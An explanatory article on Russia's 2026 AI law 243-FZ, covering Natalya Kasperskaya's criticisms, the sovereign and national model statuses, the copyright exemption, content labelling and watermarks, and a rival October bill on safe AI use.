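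Developers have begun to use such methods at scale. Anthropic is adding invisible watermarks to text from supported Claude models and adding information about origin to files, according to *Claude will mark AI-generated content with hidden identifiers* (2026). Models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026 must support these markings from release.

Watermarks fail in different ways from captions. Rewording a text replaces many of the words that carry the watermark, and running an image through a second AI model can blur the pattern. A screenshot usually loses the information attached to a file. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. Anyone who learns how to add the mark could also put it on a genuine recording and dismiss the recording as AI. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a human made something, though finding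 one is still fairly good evidence that AI did.

### What an inspector could enforce

A fine for a missing label requires proof that AI made the content. If there is no watermark, the inspector has to rely on detection software, and even a good detector wrongly flags many items when most content is genuine. Suppose people upload a million videos in a day and 50,000 are AI-made. A detector that is right 95% of the time flags 47,500 of those, but it also flags 47,500 of the 950,000 genuine videos. Half of the flagged videos are genuine, so the state could hardly issue fines on that basis.

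Bill 1069302-8 covers video "altered" with AI as well as video made by it. Many phones use AI to sharpen pictures or reduce noise as they record. Unless the law exempts this sort of editing, much ordinary video will need a label, and viewers will soon stop paying attention to the labels.

Deepfakes are a real problem for Russian officials. *Международный опыт распознавания и маркировки ИИ-контента*, a review for an interdepartmental group on deepfakes, gives figures of 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 and 8 million in 2025. Its sources include companies that sell fraud detection, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But fraudsters will not label their fakes, whatever the fine, because they are already breaking laws with heavier penalties. A requirement for users to label AI content would mostly affect advertisers, media companies and hobbyists, who would comply if labelling were easy.

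Duties on developers and large platforms would be easier to enforce. There are few such companies, and an inspector can test whether a Russian image generator adds a watermark or whether a social network removes it on upload. These duties would still miss foreign and open models, but the state would not have to guess how millions of individuals made their videos. The button in Law 243-FZ is too little to require of platforms, and the August amendments put the main duty on the people the state is least able to check.

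Marina Kim, first deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, has suggested that content made without AI may have to carry the label instead, according to Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме высказались о маркировке созданного без использования ИИ контента* (2026). This makes more sense as AI content becomes the norm. Both honest and dishonest authors would have a reason to want the label, so it would require proof, such as a cryptographic signature that a camera adds to each recording as it is made.

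## Why did she oppose the 2026 AI law, and what were the replies?

Kasperskaya opposed the law because she saw it as a support programme for two AI developers, although the government had set out to regulate AI. She published her criticism on Telegram at the start of July 2026, when the bill was already in the Duma, and repeated it after the vote. The text of Law 243-FZ supports several of her points, but others are overstated. Many businesses viewed the law more favourably than she did, mainly because they had feared the earlier version more.

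### How the bill shrank

The Ministry of Digital Development published the first version of the law on 18 March 2026 as a bill on the "fundamentals of state regulation" of the areas where AI is used. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) described it as covering AI systems from development through deployment to use. According to dig.watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026), operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal bodies responsible for protecting information would have run security checks on "trusted" models. That sounds a lot like the check Kasperskaya's working group wanted, probably with the same testers.

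Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that businesses and the presidential council that reviews civil legislation objected. By 21 May the government had dropped the restrictions on training data, so developers could use any available dataset. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the bill still included trusted models at that point, along with two apparently new categories, "sovereign" and "national".

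The June rewrite went much further. ServerNews's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) reported that the text due before a government commission on 22 June had 13 articles on 13 pages and covered only models with more than a billion parameters. It no longer included trusted models or compulsory labelling. According to CNews, the government had also abandoned the idea of banning foreign models. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the rewrite left copyright, responsibility for what neural networks produce, data centres and cross-border models to later by-laws. Copyright was back in the text by the time deputies voted.

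The Duma Council circulated the bill on 25 June. Deputies had finished the first reading by 7 July and passed the second and third readings together on 8 July. The Federation Council approved the law on 17 July, and it was published with Putin's signature on 26 July.

### What the law contains

Law 243-FZ defines AI in general, but nearly all its rules concern large foundation models. To count as one, a program must perform intellectual tasks at least about as well as a person, handle many different tasks, serve as a base for other software, and have at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A billion is small for a chatbot. One of the Chinese models Yandex has built on has 235 billion. But the definition leaves out small or specialised programs, including most of the scoring software a benefits office might use.

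Within this class, a developer can apply for sovereign or national status. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions common to both. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second citizenship controls more than half the votes. It must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. And the model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The two statuses differ in how much may come from abroad:

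| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company carries out every stage | A Russian company determines and changes the essential characteristics, which the government will list |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Reproducibility | The developer must make it possible to repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
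| The ministry's example | GigaChat, from Sber | YandexGPT, from Yandex |

The examples come from Roman Kuznetsov of the Ministry of Digital Development, whom Rossiyskaya Gazeta cited in July.

The values check is the oddest of these conditions. A 2022 presidential decree lists traditional values, including patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, but the AI law leaves the government to decide how to test a model for them. LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026) pointed out that the state would in effect be certifying a set of numbers. An examiner could only sample the model's answers, which may change when a user rewords the question. The check also gives officials power over content, which the working-group draft risked doing by accident.

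In return, developers with either status can receive state support, including access to domestic computing infrastructure and to data from federal information systems. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Developers with neither status don't get this exemption, so they may have to negotiate with each rights holder or use only openly licensed material.

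The general organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The statuses, the copyright exemption and the developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027.

### Support in place of regulation

In a post that ComNews quoted, Kasperskaya wrote of the June bill, "Why support use is entirely unclear, since one can simply use it." She is right that the bill's purpose changed. The March title referred to state regulation, while the final one refers to support for the development of AI technologies. Denuo's lawyers, who have no obvious stake in her dispute with the ministry, also describe the adopted text as mainly an incentive for developers.

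Her joke about use is mistaken, though, because the support goes to companies that build models, not to people who use them. Large models are expensive to build, so a state that wants one made at home has an ordinary economic reason to help pay for it. On the day of the vote she also complained that the law only prescribes the use of AI. The closest provision lets the government list sectors where only sovereign or national models may be used. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), this limits the choice of model, so an organisation could presumably still do without AI. But Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko spoke more loosely in September of sectors where such models "can or must" be used, so her reading remains possible.

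Companies had their own reasons to welcome the change. BFM.ru reported on 5 July that some market participants preferred the new text to the old one, though they admitted it had disputable clauses. For example, a bank that adapts someone else's model would have had an operator's duties under the March draft but has almost no duties under the final law. This saves the bank money but doesn't help a customer who gets a wrong answer about a mortgage, and Kasperskaya's objection is about such customers.

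### Does the law limit any critical use?

Kasperskaya wrote that the ministry's bill did not limit where organisations may use AI. The power to reserve sectors for Russian models is a partial exception. In Vesti's *В законе об ИИ представлены определения национальной современной модели* (2026), Grigorenko named education and public administration among the sectors that matter most to the state. Both are on Kasperskaya's list of critical areas.

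The law lets the government decide whose chatbot may be used, but that doesn't settle Kasperskaya's question of whether a chatbot should replace a textbook at all. A school could replace its history textbook with GigaChat once GigaChat had sovereign status, and the law would not require anyone to judge whether pupils learn history from it.

Even the limit on suppliers will take years to apply fully. An organisation in a reserved sector that is already using another model on 1 March 2027 may keep it until 1 September 2032, provided that the data is processed and stored in Russia, so a ministry worried about the coming list has an incentive to install its preferred foreign model before March 2027. Kasperskaya is therefore largely right on this objection. The exception she leaves out protects the state from dependence on foreign suppliers but does little to protect citizens from bad uses of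 AI.

### Made in Russia, but safe?

Her complaint about the word "sovereign" is that the bill defines it essentially by geography, as AI created in Russia, and that this has replaced the idea of trusted AI. A supporter of the bill, the Duma deputy Anton Tkachev, came close to confirming it. He told the television channel Zvezda, in *В ГД раскрыли понятия суверенных и национальных моделей ИИ* (2026), that a sovereign model is one "with Russian registration", from the hardware to the "brains". (If the hardware really had to be Russian, it is hard to see how any model could qualify soon. Russia's own Baikal AI accelerators are not due until about 2029 or 2030.)

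The law's text is somewhat better than either of them suggests. Developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure, set rules for operating it, and keep documentation good enough for someone to assess whether it is safe to use. Sovereign models must also be reproducible, which helps security because an examiner who can retrace the training can find out which data went in and look for material that someone planted to make the model misbehave. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports Kasperskaya as claiming that the law has no security safeguards at all, but that claim goes too far.

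The law lacks an independent security test. The developer takes the measures and writes the documents, and the only outside check the law itself describes is for legality and values. A model could pass that check and still leak a user's files to anyone who asks in the right way. The by-laws might add a proper security test, but the law does not require the government to write one.

The security duties also apply only to developers with sovereign or national status. A company that offers a large model without seeking either status loses the benefits but avoids the duties. If the aim were safety, one would expect the duties to depend on what a model is used for, or at least on how many people use it.

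Russian origin doesn't guarantee quality. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat are built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex has said that it began training from Qwen's weights. GigaChat, which looks the most sovereign, failed at some fairly basic tasks in the same tests. These are one newspaper's tests, and models change quickly, but they illustrate her point, since a school choosing by status could end up with the weaker product.

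### Sber, Yandex and everyone else

Kasperskaya also argued that the bill was designed to help two companies, Sber and Yandex. The ministry used the same two companies as its examples, which gives her claim some support. SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) had matched Sber to the "sovereign" category and Yandex to the "national" one in June, before the bill reached the Duma.

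Artem Karpov, operating director of ArchiTech AI, partly agreed. He told ComNews that rules built around national foundation models strengthen the largest players, which already have the infrastructure, computing power and data, though he wouldn't say the law was written for particular companies. He added that the law gives very little to firms in the Russian market that build applications, fit AI into other companies' work, or help those companies deal safely with several suppliers.

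Karpov's version is more convincing than Kasperskaya's, because the national category is wider than one company. It allows open foreign components, so T-Bank and the mobile operator MTS, whose models are also based on Qwen, might qualify too. The data centre must be Russian-owned, but apparently the developer doesn't have to own it, so a smaller company could rent space in one. But when officials had worked out criteria for national status in August, CNews judged that far from every AI company could meet them. The likely result is an advantage for perhaps half a dozen large firms, with Sber in the strongest position.

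The copyright exemption may be the most valuable part of that advantage. If two companies want to train a model on the same million news articles, all freely readable online, the one with national status can go ahead, while the other has to make agreements with the publishers. The time and legal fees could cost a small company more than the training itself. ARPP's members make software of all kinds, and many would lack national status, so Kasperskaya is defending their interests here as well as the public's.

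Her weakest criticism of the bill was her prediction that it would "lead to the collapse of the domestic AI industry". The law places few burdens on anyone, and Russian developers have much larger problems, including a funding gap that a fairer law would not have closed. According to bne IntelliNews, all Russian players together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies plan to invest at least $635 billion in 2026.

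### Thirteen days

On 11 July BFM.ru reported Kasperskaya's complaint that the law ignored experts' views and went from introduction to adoption in a week, which she called unprecedented for the IT industry. She exaggerated the speed, since the final vote came 13 days after Парламентская газета reported, on 25 June, that the Duma Council had circulated the bill. Her own earlier post also dated the introduction to the last week of June.

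Thirteen days is still very fast for a country's first general law on AI. RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) reported that the second and third readings took place on the same day. That left anyone outside the Duma almost no chance to read the amended text before it passed.

The ministry took public comments for four weeks in March and April, and the softer June text shows that it listened to some of them. But people were commenting on an earlier bill about trusted models and operators' duties, not on the June version, which had a different title and purpose. Senator Sheikin said in Vesti's *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал, какой вклад СФ внес в закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) that an expert section in the upper house had worked on AI regulation for five years. He said the authorities had considered all its proposals, adopting some and leaving others for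 later or for government decrees. His account answers the charge that nobody consulted experts at all, but it doesn't explain the hurry, especially as most of the substantive provisions would not apply until March 2027.

### The missing rights

Kasperskaya said the bill almost entirely lacked four protections for citizens: privacy, the right to be informed, protection from decisions made by technical systems alone, and the right to opt out of AI. This is a fair description of Law 243-FZ. The law requires notices to users about who owns the content a model generates and on what terms they may use it, but a patient would not learn from these notices that software had read a scan.

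Russian law outside the AI law contains more relevant rules than her list suggests. The personal data law already prohibits decisions with legal consequences that are based solely on automated processing of a person's data, unless that person has agreed in writing or another federal law allows it. The person can object, and the organisation must consider the objection. But a bank can include the consent in the papers a customer signs for a loan, and the rule no longer applies if an official approves whatever the software recommends, because the decision is then not solely automated. The AI law could have closed both gaps but did not.

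### A framework for the government to fill

The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, defended the law's lack of detail as deliberate. LINUX.ORG.RU, quoting Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported him as saying that the government would receive the powers it needed and work out the specific rules in by-laws, so as not to lose time. This makes sense, because a threshold of a billion parameters may be outdated in three years, and a decree is much easier to change than a statute.

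Kasperskaya had objected to this, saying that the bill gave the government too much authority. She worries that the decrees will omit protections. An expert named Batulin, quoted in the same LINUX.ORG.RU article, thought the framework law harmless in itself, but expected a growing number of decrees that small developers would lack the resources to follow. They could both turn out to be right if the government writes detailed procedures for obtaining status and nothing about risky uses.

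The law requires the government to decide how developers obtain the two statuses, which sectors to reserve for their models, and how to verify compliance. A draft resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development, which rewrote the bill, the main regulator. In July Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected the first by-laws in the autumn, but in October the ministry was still preparing its six decrees. Companies were already preparing for a market divided by status, according to Kommersant's *Рынок набирается синтетического ума* (2026). The details still to be settled matter more than the statute to a developer deciding whether to move its data centre or change its shareholders before March.

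### The October draft

In October 2026, after Law 243-FZ had taken effect, a rival expert bill appeared, titled "On the safe use of artificial intelligence systems". It provides for a register of trusted systems, a right to refuse AI, and human review. These provisions are similar to those Kasperskaya had found missing in July.

The bill very probably comes from the Federation Council. In May, *Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026) described a draft with the same title and attributed it to the council's working group on federal AI laws. This appears to be Kasperskaya's group, since the chamber, the subject and the idea of trust all match. If so, the October text developed from the working group's draft, though it now covers AI systems in general rather than only generative AI.

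The May article is further evidence that the ministry was revising its own bill, not her group's. The two sides also differed on copyright. The senators' group wanted to make training possible without changing existing law, whereas Law 243-FZ created an exemption for favoured developers.

Kasperskaya does not appear to have publicly endorsed the October version, though she is unlikely to oppose it. It does not seem to have reached the Duma, so it has no official standing, but a single senator could introduce it.

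The right to refuse would need careful drafting. A patient can refuse to have AI read a scan and wait for a doctor to read it unaided, but a bank can't sensibly let customers opt out of the software that checks every payment for fraud, because thieves would opt out too. The bill would also have to be compatible with a law that already ranks models by origin. For example, GigaChat might be sovereign and still fail the check for the trusted register. A school in a reserved sector would then need to know whether it could use GigaChat, a trusted model without Russian status, or neither.
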